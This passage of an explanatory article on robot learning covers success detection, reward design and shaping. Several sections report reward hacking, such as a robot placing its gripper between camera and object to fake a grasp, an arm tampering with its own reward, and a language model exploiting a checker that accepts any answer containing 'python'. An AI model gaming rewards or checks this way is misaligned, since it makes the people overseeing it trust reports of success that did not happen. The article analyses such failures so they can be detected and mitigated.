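At 1 m/s, with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the required distance is 0.41 m. If obstacles can also move at up to 1 m/s, it rises to 1.06 m, and the guarantee is then only that the robot will have stopped before any collision. The proof assumes that the robot can brake as hard as b on this floor, decides at least every ε seconds and faces no obstacle faster than the assumed maximum. A striker that kept such distances from its opponents would also lose most duels.

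Another method is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model of the robot and its surroundings can reach. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt another group's behaviour tree for a drone as closely as their software allowed, checked whether the drone always lands when its battery is critical, and found a case in which it does not. Some nodes in this tree have memory, so a sequence resumes the child that was still running instead of starting again with the first. After a low-battery reading, the tree kept resuming a navigation action and skipped the battery check, so it missed the drop from low to critical. The other group's check had not caught this because their list of requirements did not include the battery.

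The result depends on a simplified world in which the drone moves on a grid of whole-number positions and nothing around it changes during a tick. In reality, the battery level and the wind can change during a tick. The program on the robot may also differ from the model. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reduces this risk with a tool that turns a behaviour tree into a formal model that engineers can both check and run on the robot.

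Such checks can also work for neural networks. Serbinowska and colleagues put one into a tree that steers a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. There are only 10,000 combinations of position and goal, so they could tabulate the network's choice for every one. They tested two such networks and verified that the drone never enters an obstacle with either. But with one of them, which had 99.95% accuracy on its training data, they found that the drone can stop short of the goal and stay there forever. A camera image has far too many possible values for such a table, so the advantage of rules is mostly that they have few inputs and a structure that people can state exactly.

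### What the rules cost

Every rule added to fix one situation can affect others. In B-Human's duel skill, a shot at goal outranks every other kick, however poor the shot's rating, but a filter can reject the shot in one cycle and allow it again in the next. The robot's choice can therefore keep changing, and the team writes in its list of known problems that the skill needs much more hysteresis, a bias toward keeping the current choice. Another listed problem is that the duel skill largely ignores pass requests from the strategy code.

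Hand-written rules also need tuning. B-Human set the NAO's top forward speed to 250 mm/s in the laboratory and 300 mm/s at RoboCup 2022, and later lowered the competition value to 270. At higher speeds the robots leaned back and drifted off course, and the corrections made them slower on average. The commanded speed only roughly matched the real one, since even some worn-out robots set to 250 mm/s walked at 300. Worn joints also made robots fall more often, so the code reduced their speed according to how loose the joints were. Much of the walking documentation lists fixes like these, including shifting the hips by up to 2 cm after a sideways step and pushing a foot down for 36 milliseconds when another robot leans on the player.

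Total effort is harder to measure. *Team Description for RoboCup 2026* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 170 students who have worked on the team since 2009, and at least 35 other teams that have built on its code. But these students also worked on vision, simulation and tools, so their number is a poor measure of the effort spent on the behaviour rules alone. Reuse also spreads that effort across other teams, which a count of one team's lines or students leaves out.

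Fast movements with changing contact are the hardest to script. For RoboCup 2022, B-Human wrote special movements to catch a robot as it fell, but removed them after the first day because they did not work well. With its new robots and reinforcement learning, the team reports walking speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, more than five times the speed set for the NAO. The new hardware is much more capable, so learning does not account for the whole difference. Still, after more than fifteen years of scripting these movements, the team chose to stop, while keeping its hand-written strategy and skills.

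### Robot programs written by language models

Language models now write some of these rules. In 2022, researchers at Google introduced Code as Policies, in which a language model turns a plain-language instruction into a short program for the robot. The program calls existing functions, such as those that locate an object or move the gripper. A person no longer had to write new code for every task, but the model depended on those functions and on examples of how to use them.

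*CaP-X* (2026) tests how well this approach works for robot arms. Its coding agents run a program, receive feedback on what happened, compare images and revise the code over several rounds. They can also save useful pieces of code as new skills. These additions make the programs substantially more robust, even when the agents have only low-level functions to build on. An agent that uses them, CaP-Agent0, comes close to human-level reliability on several manipulation tasks in simulation and on real robots, without task-specific training.

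This makes rules much easier to write and repair. An agent that watched the striker stand still in front of the ball could add the missing sequence and try again, without a programmer spending days observing the robot. Movement benefits less, because the programs still combine existing functions for perception and control, and the results for robot arms do not show that an agent could script a fast kick by a humanoid. Worn joints and slippery floors still require trials on the real robot.

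The program is still readable, but its users may know it less well than the student knew the 1996 rules. An agent can also add exceptions faster than people can work out how they interact, so automatic checks like those of Serbinowska and colleagues become more useful. An agent that revises its own code also needs a signal of whether each attempt succeeded. If the success detector counts a ball that rolled past the post as a goal, the agent will keep the faulty version, just as a learning robot would reinforce the wrong action.

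## Defining and measuring success

Any measurement of success checks for something that usually accompanies success, so a learning robot may find ways to satisfy the check without succeeding. For example, a light beam along a goal line can detect a ball by registering a 1 whenever something interrupts it. The robot's foot can also interrupt the beam, which registers a 1 even if the ball never enters the goal.

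### Where the number comes from

Sensors suit tasks that leave a physical trace. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, gives the example of thermal cameras that track liquids, and notes that someone must set up such equipment again for every new task. A simulator needs no such equipment because it already stores the ball's position and can compare it with the goal line.

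On a real robot, a person can watch each episode and press a key to record whether the robot succeeded, but then someone has to be present throughout training. An image classifier can take over this job. It is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to estimate the probability that the task is done.

*A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning* (Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl, 2021) compares training on a simulator's own success signal with training on the output of a classifier that judges success from images. With one learning algorithm, a simulated arm that had to push an object to a target succeeded 90% of the time after training on the simulator's signal and 72% after training on the classifier's. For an arm that only had to reach a target, the figures were 97% and 62%. The reaching arm sometimes hid the target from the camera, so the image did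 not show whether the arm had reached it.

### An image classifier, step by step

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a real robot arm on four assembly tasks, such as pushing a memory module into its slot on a computer's mainboard. They built a separate classifier for each task, because a finished job looks different in each:

1. A person steers the arm through short attempts and holds down a button whenever the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button down count as successes and all others as failures. This gives about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task.
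2. The person deliberately includes near misses, such as a module that is half inserted, tilted or in the wrong slot. Without them, the classifier might treat any module near the slot as a success.
3. Pictures from the cameras on the arm's wrist pass through an image network that has already learned to pick out visual features from a large photo collection. This network stays fixed, and a small network on top of it learns to turn the features into a score f.
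4. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1.
5. The robot receives a reward of 1 if this number is above 0.85, which requires f to be above about 1.73, and 0 otherwise.
6. The classifier does not change while the arm learns.

The classifier's cut-off of 0.85 rejects more doubtful cases than 0.5 would, so fewer failures are rewarded but some real successes go unrewarded. The final policies succeeded in 98 to 100 of 100 test attempts per task. The classifier was only part of the reason, because the arm also learned from 20 demonstrations per task and from a person's corrections during training.

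### Asking a vision-language model

A researcher can show a vision-language model pictures of an attempt and ask whether the robot did the task. The model needs no labelled examples of that task, but its accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.5 as a success detector. On a simulated task of closing a faucet, its accuracy was 42% when it was given only the current image, and 100% when it was also given images of the starting position and an example of the finished task. When the arm was far from its position in an expert's recording, the model detected only 20% of successes.

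Liu and colleagues therefore compare every frame of an episode with a generated video of the task done correctly. If no frame comes close, the episode gets no success reward and they don't query the model. Otherwise, the model judges the closest frame. With an added reward for following the video, this method worked better than five other reward models on 12 simulated tasks that robots learned from scratch.

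Broader tests have been less encouraging. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole. Cropping the images to the relevant region raised the best score by 2.3 points. The tests did not include GPT-5.5 or the strongest models released since, which may do better.

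In that comparison, all five detectors trained specifically to judge success scored below the general models they were built from, though two were only slightly lower. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a detector judging new attempts by a robot model it had seen in training. With unfamiliar laboratories and robots, however, the detector was no better at telling successes from failures than the general model it was built from.

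The direction of the errors also matters. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of one model's written reasoning and noticed that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, although they did not measure this systematically. In one case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, erred in both directions. It gave 2 points out of 5 to an arm that had opened a drawer as instructed, and full marks to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it belonged on.

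### How small errors become large ones

Suppose a robot scores in 5% of its episodes. Its detector recognises every goal, but also counts 3% of failed episodes as goals. In 1,000 episodes, the robot is rewarded for

- 50 real goals, and
- 0.03 × 950 = 28.5 failures.

If a detector recognizes every success but also rewards 3% of failures, its reliability depends on how often the robot succeeds. For a robot that succeeds in 5% of episodes, the detector is right about 97% of all episodes, but only 64% of the episodes it rewards are successes. That share falls to 25% for a beginner that succeeds 1% of the time and rises to 97% for a robot that succeeds half the time. The rewards are therefore least reliable at the start of training, when successes are rare.

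False successes can be much more common than in this example. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated episodes flagged as successful, 500 for each of two tasks. In the transfer task, 47.6% of these episodes had actually failed, as had 31.8% in the insertion task.

When a success signal wrongly rewards failed episodes, the harm depends on whether the robot can cause the errors. If they occur at random in 3% of failed episodes, a behaviour that succeeds with probability p receives an average reward of p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.03 + 0.97p. This average still rises with p, so the behaviour most likely to succeed still receives the highest average reward, and the errors mainly slow learning.

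Now suppose the detector makes errors in only one situation, when a ball rests against the outside of the post, which it always counts as a goal. If the robot can get the ball there 60% of the time but into the goal only 5% of the time, aiming for the post earns twelve times as much reward. Each reward makes the robot aim there more often, so the detector's error rate climbs far above the original 3%. Trial and error finds such mistakes the same way it finds good shots, because a false goal earns the same reward as a real one.

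Gupta and Joshi (2026) found this pattern in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of language models, which also train on automatic checks of success. In one study, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped, and 75.9% when none were. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's rate of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A robot has to move to trigger a checker's errors, which may make some of them harder to reach, but the same argument about rewards applies.

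### Reward hacking by robots

The simulated striker that stood on the ball was exploiting a helper reward. Learning systems can also hack rewards by exploiting the mistakes of a success detector or a human judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a case from 2017 in which people judged a robot's attempts to grasp an object by watching through a camera. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Depth is hard to judge from a single camera view, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, many involving loopholes in rewards.

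Classifiers have the same weakness. Singh describes an arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to hold a peculiar position that the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was still off the marker. The classifier's examples of failure did not include that position. The remedy was to keep retraining the classifier as the robot learned, with the robot's latest images as failures and the user's original pictures as successes. The user also labelled 25 to 75 of the robot's images. With this method, real arms learned tasks such as putting a book on a shelf in one to four hours.

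A robot may not find a flaw in its reward for a long time. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that could tamper with its own reward by moving into a certain region. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal this. But once the arm's target happened to lie inside that region, the standard learning algorithm consistently found the flaw.

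Reward hacking can also increase while the robot gets better at its task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. The table shows the outcomes, averaged over several training runs.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
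|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on the simulator's success signal | 31.1% | 15.7% |

On a real arm, the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with the policies trained using Robometer, but only to 10.0% with those trained on the simulator's signal. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have missed this and concluded that Robometer was working.

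Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training methods that penalise a policy for straying far from its starting point. At the optimum,

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × eˢʳ

where r is the attempt's reward and s grows as the penalty weakens. With weak training, a kind of outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and only 0.32 overall, because most failures achieved very little. As a rough calculation, give every attempt the average score of its kind and set s = 2. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, not far from what happened.

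Researchers can also use the formula as a test before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and check whether any recognisable kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The test was correct in all nine of the group's comparisons, seven of them predicted in advance.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, generated the pictures again and used Robometer to score the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then adds nothing to the score, because the new pictures show that drawer in its original position. With this change, wrong-drawer failures rose no more than they did with the simulator's own signal.

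### What a correct success signal leaves out

Even a perfect detector measures only what its designer chose. A goal counts the same if the robot falls over while kicking, strips a gear, fouls an opponent or takes nine seconds over a shot from close range. In the drawer experiment, training on the simulator's exact signal still made the robot more likely to pull the upper drawer further open. The share of attempts in which it did so rose by about 5 percentage points, though the margin of error was nearly as large. Some of these attempts counted as successes because the robot had also opened the middle drawer.

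Systems with the same success rate can also differ greatly in speed. In Johannsmeier and Narang's peg-insertion task, an older system and their new one both succeeded in every test attempt, but the older one took 3.88 seconds on average and the new one 2.17. Discounting favours the faster policy during training, even when success rates are equal.

Designers can add a penalty for each fall or foul, or end the episode as a failure when one happens. If they use a penalty, they must decide how many goals a fall is worth. If they end the episode, a harmless fall counts the same as one that breaks the robot's leg.

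### Turning written requirements into a number

Signal temporal logic offers another way to combine requirements, by defining a number for how well an attempt met a written formula. Suppose a robot has to score within ten seconds and always stay at least 0.3 m from its opponents. In the notation of the logic, this is

φ = ◇[0,10] (b ≥ 0) ∧ □[0,10] (d − 0.3 ≥ 0)

Here b is the ball's distance past the goal line in metres, negative before it crosses, and d is the distance to the nearest opponent. The formula ignores the goalposts for simplicity. The symbol ◇ means "at some time", □ means "at all times" and ∧ means "and".

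The number is called robustness, a different use of the word from a policy's ability to cope with new conditions. It measures the margin by which an attempt satisfies or violates the formula. "At some time" takes the largest value over the ten seconds, "at all times" takes the smallest, and "and" takes the smaller of the two results:

ρ = min( max b, min (d − 0.3) )

| Attempt | Largest b | Smallest d | Robustness ρ | Goal signal |
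|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball stops far from the goal | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| The ball stops just short | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| The robot scores but gets too close to an opponent | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1 |
| The robot scores and keeps its distance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

Robustness ranks the two failed shots, which a goal signal cannot do, and it is positive only when the attempt meets both requirements. But only the worst requirement affects the score. In the second attempt, staying further from the opponent would not change it. The units also matter, because they determine which requirement counts as the worst. If the designer had measured the distance to opponents in centimetres and the ball in metres, small violations of the distance rule would outweigh everything else.

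*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* trains robots on a smoothed form of this number, in which the other requirements keep some influence. The method, STL-guided Stein variational policy gradient, runs a policy in a simulator, calculates how a small change in each action would have changed the robustness, and adjusts the policy to increase it. It trains 64 policies at once, which share improvements if they behave alike but also push each other towards different behaviour.

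The researchers compared the new method with three standard learning algorithms, which received detailed rewards written with the help of a coding agent. The new method had the highest average success rate on five of six simulated tasks. In one of these, a drone had to hover in one region, enter a second within two seconds and then fly home. The new method succeeded 87.7% of the time, and none of the other three exceeded 0.02%. When a drone had to hit a ball into a target, the new method succeeded 11.3% of the time and the others never did.

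These comparisons favour the new method in one respect, because they measured success with the formula it had trained on, while the other algorithms had trained on something else. When the same method used the detailed reward instead of the formula, success on the hovering task fell to 45.2%. With one policy instead of 64, it fell to zero. So both the formula and the group of policies contributed to the method's success.

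The researchers then retrained the policies for real drones. In the ball-hitting task, the drone touched the ball in a third of 60 attempts and sent it into the target twice. The drone crashed after one of those two shots, and the researchers counted only the other as a success, although a sensor in the target would have registered both.

### Can one number express any task?

Robustness still reduces all the requirements to one number, and researchers disagree about whether that is always possible. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter supports the idea with the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues went further and argued that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities we associate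 with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills.

Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that many problems involve several objectives, and that collapsing them into one number loses information. Suppose, for example, that in soccer reckless play scores in 90% of episodes and causes a fall in 50%, careful play scores in 40% with no falls, and moderate play scores in 60% with falls in 25%. The designer gives a reward of 1 for a goal and subtracts w for a fall. Reckless play earns the most if w is below 1, and careful play if w is above 1. Moderate play never earns the most for any w, even though a team that needs to score in at least half its episodes, with as few falls as possible, would choose it.

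The team would do better to alternate between reckless and careful play, as a defender of single rewards can point out, since this gives 65% goals for the same 25% falls. But the reward doesn't lead the robot to this plan, because at w = 1 reckless play, careful play and every mixture of them earn the same. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make it easier to change priorities later, and that a powerful system maximising a single number would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

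Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Their argument can be adapted to a soccer robot that must dribble past two cones on the same side, either both on the left or both on the right. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first cone on the left or right, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. Each permitted route must earn more than each forbidden one, so the two permitted routes must together earn more than the two forbidden ones. But the permitted routes together earn (L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂), and the forbidden ones earn (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂), which is the same amount, so no such reward can express this task.

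The problem disappears if the robot's description of its situation records which side of the first cone it passed. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for passing the second cone on the same side. This counterexample shows that a reward may need memory, but leaves open whether a single number is enough once it has that memory.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) identifies the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a single reward to represent them. One condition is that the person would risk any bad outcome if the risk were small enough and the possible gain large enough. A designer who would not accept any chance of the robot injuring a spectator, however many goals it scored, violates this condition. Such a designer needs a hard limit on what the robot may do, in addition to a reward.

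## Getting learning started when reward comes only at the end

A robot that learns only from a success signal faces two difficulties, no matter how accurate its success detector is. It has to succeed for the first time by luck, and the algorithm then has to work out which of the many actions in that episode led to the success.

### The wait for a first success

If an untrained robot scores with probability p in each episode, its first goal takes 1/p episodes on average. For p = 0.01 that is 100 episodes, but the wait varies widely, and the robot has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not scoring in the first 100. If each episode and its reset take 30 seconds, 100 episodes take 50 minutes. At p = 0.0001 the average wait is 83 hours. Asada and colleagues' calculation with nine motor commands shows roughly how quickly p shrinks as the goal gets further away.

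Many current algorithms run a batch of episodes, compare the results and then change the policy once. If each episode succeeds with probability p, a batch of 8 contains no success with probability (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.01, this is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

### How a policy gradient uses goals and misses

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and derives the policy from those estimates. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's settings θ directly to raise the average reward J. If the reward R is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, with no discount, J is the probability of success.

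The algorithm needs the slope of J with respect to θ, written ∇J, but has no formula for how the ball rolls. It can do without one. J is the sum, over every possible episode τ, of the episode's probability P(τ) times its reward R(τ). Changing θ changes only the probabilities, and the slope of P equals P times the slope of log P, so

∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

P(τ) is a product of the probabilities of the starting position, of each choice the robot made and of each response by the world. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and θ affects only the robot's choices:

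∇log P(τ) = Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s. The formula has no term for the physics. The algorithm runs some episodes and makes each action in them more likely in proportion to the episode's reward R. To reduce noise, it usually subtracts the batch's average reward b first, so each episode's weight is R − b.

Take a robot with a single choice, shooting left or right of a goalkeeper who always covers the right. Left always scores and right never does. The policy shoots left with probability 0.25, and θ is the log-odds of doing so. In a typical batch of 8 the robot shoots left twice and right six times, so b = 0.25. The slope of log π is 0.75 for a left shot and −0.25 for a right shot, which gives an average of

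[2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.25) × (−0.25)] / 8 = 0.1875

With a step size of 1, θ increases by this amount, which raises the probability of shooting left from 25% to about 29%. A quarter of the change comes from the misses, which make right shots less likely.

If all eight episodes fail, every R is 0 and so is b. If all eight succeed, they are all 1. Either way, R − b is 0 for every episode and the policy doesn't change. Without the subtraction, a batch of successes would make every action in it more likely, whether or not the action helped. A discount would restore some information by making successes count for more when the robot reaches the goal sooner.

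| Success probability p | Average wait for a first success | Batches of 8 with both outcomes | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 episodes | 8% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 10 episodes | 57% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 episodes | 94% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 episodes | 99% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 episodes | 57% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 episodes | 8% | 0.0099 |

In the two-shot example, the slope of J is exactly p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and 25 times smaller at p = 0.01. A given change in θ also changes p less when p is near 0 or 1, so the gain per update is proportional to p²(1 − p)². By this formula, raising p from 1% to 10% takes about three and a half times as many updates as raising it from 10% to 90%. Some algorithms divide the differences in each batch by their spread, which gives a single success more weight but doesn't help when a batch has no successes.

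Real episodes contain many actions that share one outcome. At 30 decisions a second, a ten-second episode has 300 actions, and a goal makes all of them more likely, including a pointless spin at the start. The spin also appears in failed episodes, which make it less likely, so the increases and decreases cancel over many batches. A well-aimed kick appears mostly in episodes that end in a goal, so it becomes more likely overall. This averaging takes more episodes when more actions share an outcome.

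### Learning from a shot that missed

Failed episodes do contain information about what the robot's actions achieve. In hockey, a puck that passes to the right of the net would have gone in if the net had stood further right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this observation into an algorithm. The policy receives the target as an input along with what the robot observes, and training goes as follows:

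1. Pick a target and run an episode. Store every step with a reward of 0 if the object is at the target afterwards and −1 if it is not.
2. Choose a place that the object did reach in this episode as a substitute target.
3. Recalculate the rewards for the substitute target and store the steps again.
4. Train on a random mixture of original and relabelled steps.

Suppose the soccer robot has to make the ball stop at the 2.0 m mark, to within 7 cm, and kicks too softly.

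| Action | Ball afterwards | Reward for the real target, 2.0 m | Reward for the substitute, 1.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to the ball | 1.0 m | −1 | −1 |
| Drive up to it | 1.0 m | −1 | −1 |
| Kick gently | 1.4 m | −1 | 0 |

If all Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.25, training on the real target lowers all three to −0.25, and the robot learns only that nothing worked. With the substitute target of 1.4 m, the gentle kick keeps its value of 0, while kicks that miss fall below 0. A neural network that handles all targets at once can extend this learning to 1.5 m and, with harder kicks, eventually to 2.0 m. The substitute targets also get harder automatically, because the robot sends the ball to more places as it improves.

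The method requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the robot chose for some other purpose. Q-learning qualifies, but the basic policy gradient does not, because its formula is valid only for episodes produced by the current policy.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the learner flips one bit at a time to turn a random string into a target string. Q-learning with a neural network solved it for strings of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling for up to 50, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible strings. They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach and to lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight places that the object reached later in the same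 episode. Using more than eight worked less well because too little of the training data then concerned the real targets. A real arm running the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after the policy was retrained with random errors of about 1 cm in the object's position.

The designer has to tell the algorithm which part of an outcome counts as a target, here the object's position, and supply a test that works for any target. Relabelling suits a task like placing a box much better than one like beating a goalkeeper, since a saved shot mainly teaches the robot how to kick the ball to the goalkeeper. The robot must also move the object by accident. If it never touches the ball, the only substitute target is the ball's current position. For the lifting task, the researchers recorded one state with the box already in the gripper and started half the training episodes from it.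 They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table. Relabelling also makes lucky actions look more dependable than they are, because if a kicked ball bounces somewhere at random, the kick is recorded as a reliable way to get it there.

### The robot that kept touching the ball

A helper reward gives the robot something to learn from before it scores its first goal. A soccer robot has to reach the ball in order to score, so one option is to reward it for each contact. Ng, Harada and Russell report a case where this was done. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such a robot may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. If each new contact earns 0.1 and a goal earns 1, a robot that taps the ball twice a second for ten seconds collects 2.0, while one that dribbles in and scores after three contacts collects only 1.3.

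One fix is to give a reward only once. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021), simulated players earn a large reward the first time the ball comes within kicking distance. After that, they earn reward only for moving the ball closer to the opponents' goal. They lose reward for moving away from the ball or sending it towards their own goal. Each of these rules closes only a loophole that the designer has thought of.

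The safe form of Ng, Harada and Russell, which pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, closes all loopholes of this type at once. Researchers call the score Φ(s) the potential of situation s, and this form potential-based. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the helper rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, which is why mathematicians call the sum telescoping. For an episode of T steps the total is

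γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on where the episode started and on nothing the robot did, so the helper reward shifts the return of every policy from that start by the same amount. Whichever policy was best before is still best. The same argument works from any later situation and gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ includes the helper reward. All actions available in a situation lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. As Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

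For the ball-touching robot, let Φ be 0.1 in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Touching the ball gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09. Letting go one step later gives −0.1, which discounting reduces to −0.09, so the cycle adds nothing to the total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps around a loop can still give a positive reward, although no policy can raise its total by looping. The 1999 theorem also has a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the physics or the original reward, a helper reward for transitions must take this form, apart from rescaling the rewards, to guarantee that it never changes the best policy.

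### When the guarantee holds

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that the potentials cancel only if the helper reward uses the same discount factor as the learner. If the two factors differed, part of each potential would remain.

The potential must also be zero in every situation that ends an episode. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. Suppose a designer instead assigns a potential of 1 to a ball in the goal, 0.9 to a ball that has rolled out beside the post, and 0 to a ball that the opponents have cleared. The robot can take a shot that scores 40% of the time and otherwise gets cleared, or it can safely roll the ball out beside the post. Without discounting, the shot is worth 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8,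 counting both the reward for a goal and the potential, while rolling the ball out is worth 0.9.

A time limit can leave a similar remainder, since the robot may be anywhere when time runs out. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds this remainder by γᵀ times the largest potential. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps, but it would be 61% after 50. Without a discount, the proof in Klassen's lecture requires every policy to reach an end state eventually.

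Designers can change the potential during training without losing the guarantee, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* can keep improving its potential as the robot learns. Lu (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the guarantee to games with several players. Lu proved that potential-based rewards preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

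Here the designer supplies a guess at the value function. Klassen gives the example of a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An attempted step makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the guess were perfect, every value left to learn would be zero and learning would be easy, but a designer with a perfect value function would not need to train the robot. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that lacks those rewards but starts its table at the potentials instead of zero.

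### A correct guarantee and a slow learner

The theorem concerns the policy that is best in the end, but a robot may take very long to find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyses a learner that has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the fraction of the distance remaining, so halfway there it is −0.5. From that point, the best step forward earns a helper reward of at most 0.12, and standing still earns 0.005 per step. Stepping into the lava ends the episode, which raises the potential to 0 and earns the learner 0.5. Over a whole episode, the discounted helper rewards add up to the same total whether the learner dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes. A learner that has never reached the goal, and whose estimates extend only a step or so ahead, will therefore favour the lava. A soccer robot whose episode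 ends when it falls over has the same problem.

The benefit of potential-based rewards also depends on the algorithm. If a policy-gradient method weights every action by the return of the whole episode, these rewards add the same −Φ(s₀) to the return of each episode from a given start, so a batch of failures remains as uninformative as before. They help algorithms that judge an action by the next few rewards and an estimate of the rest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that the policy gradient is in theory the same with and without such rewards. In practice, the choice of network and exploration method can keep a robot from reaching the best policy in reasonable time.

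Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewarding a simulated arm either for having the object near the target or for moving it closer. They tested several variants, but the arm solved none of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. The researchers suggest two reasons. The reward measured distance, while success meant having the object within a fixed radius of the target at the end. Also, a clumsy arm mostly pushes the box the wrong way, so the resulting penalties sometimes taught it not to touch the box.

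Designers of soccer robots still write most helper rewards by hand. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) switches between separate sets of reward terms for dribbling, kicking, moving and trapping, because a reward for speeding the ball up would conflict with one for slowing it down.

### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

Demonstrations shorten the wait for a first success by raising the starting value of p, the success rate, though how far they raise it varies widely. Tsao and colleagues used a policy that had learned from demonstrations of 90 simulated household tasks. Before further training, it succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time on the 16 tasks they used. They also used π₀, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters, on four tasks where it started with success rates of 10% to 30%. For batches of 8 attempts, raising p from 1% to 30% increases the share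 of batches with both successes and failures from 8% to 94%.

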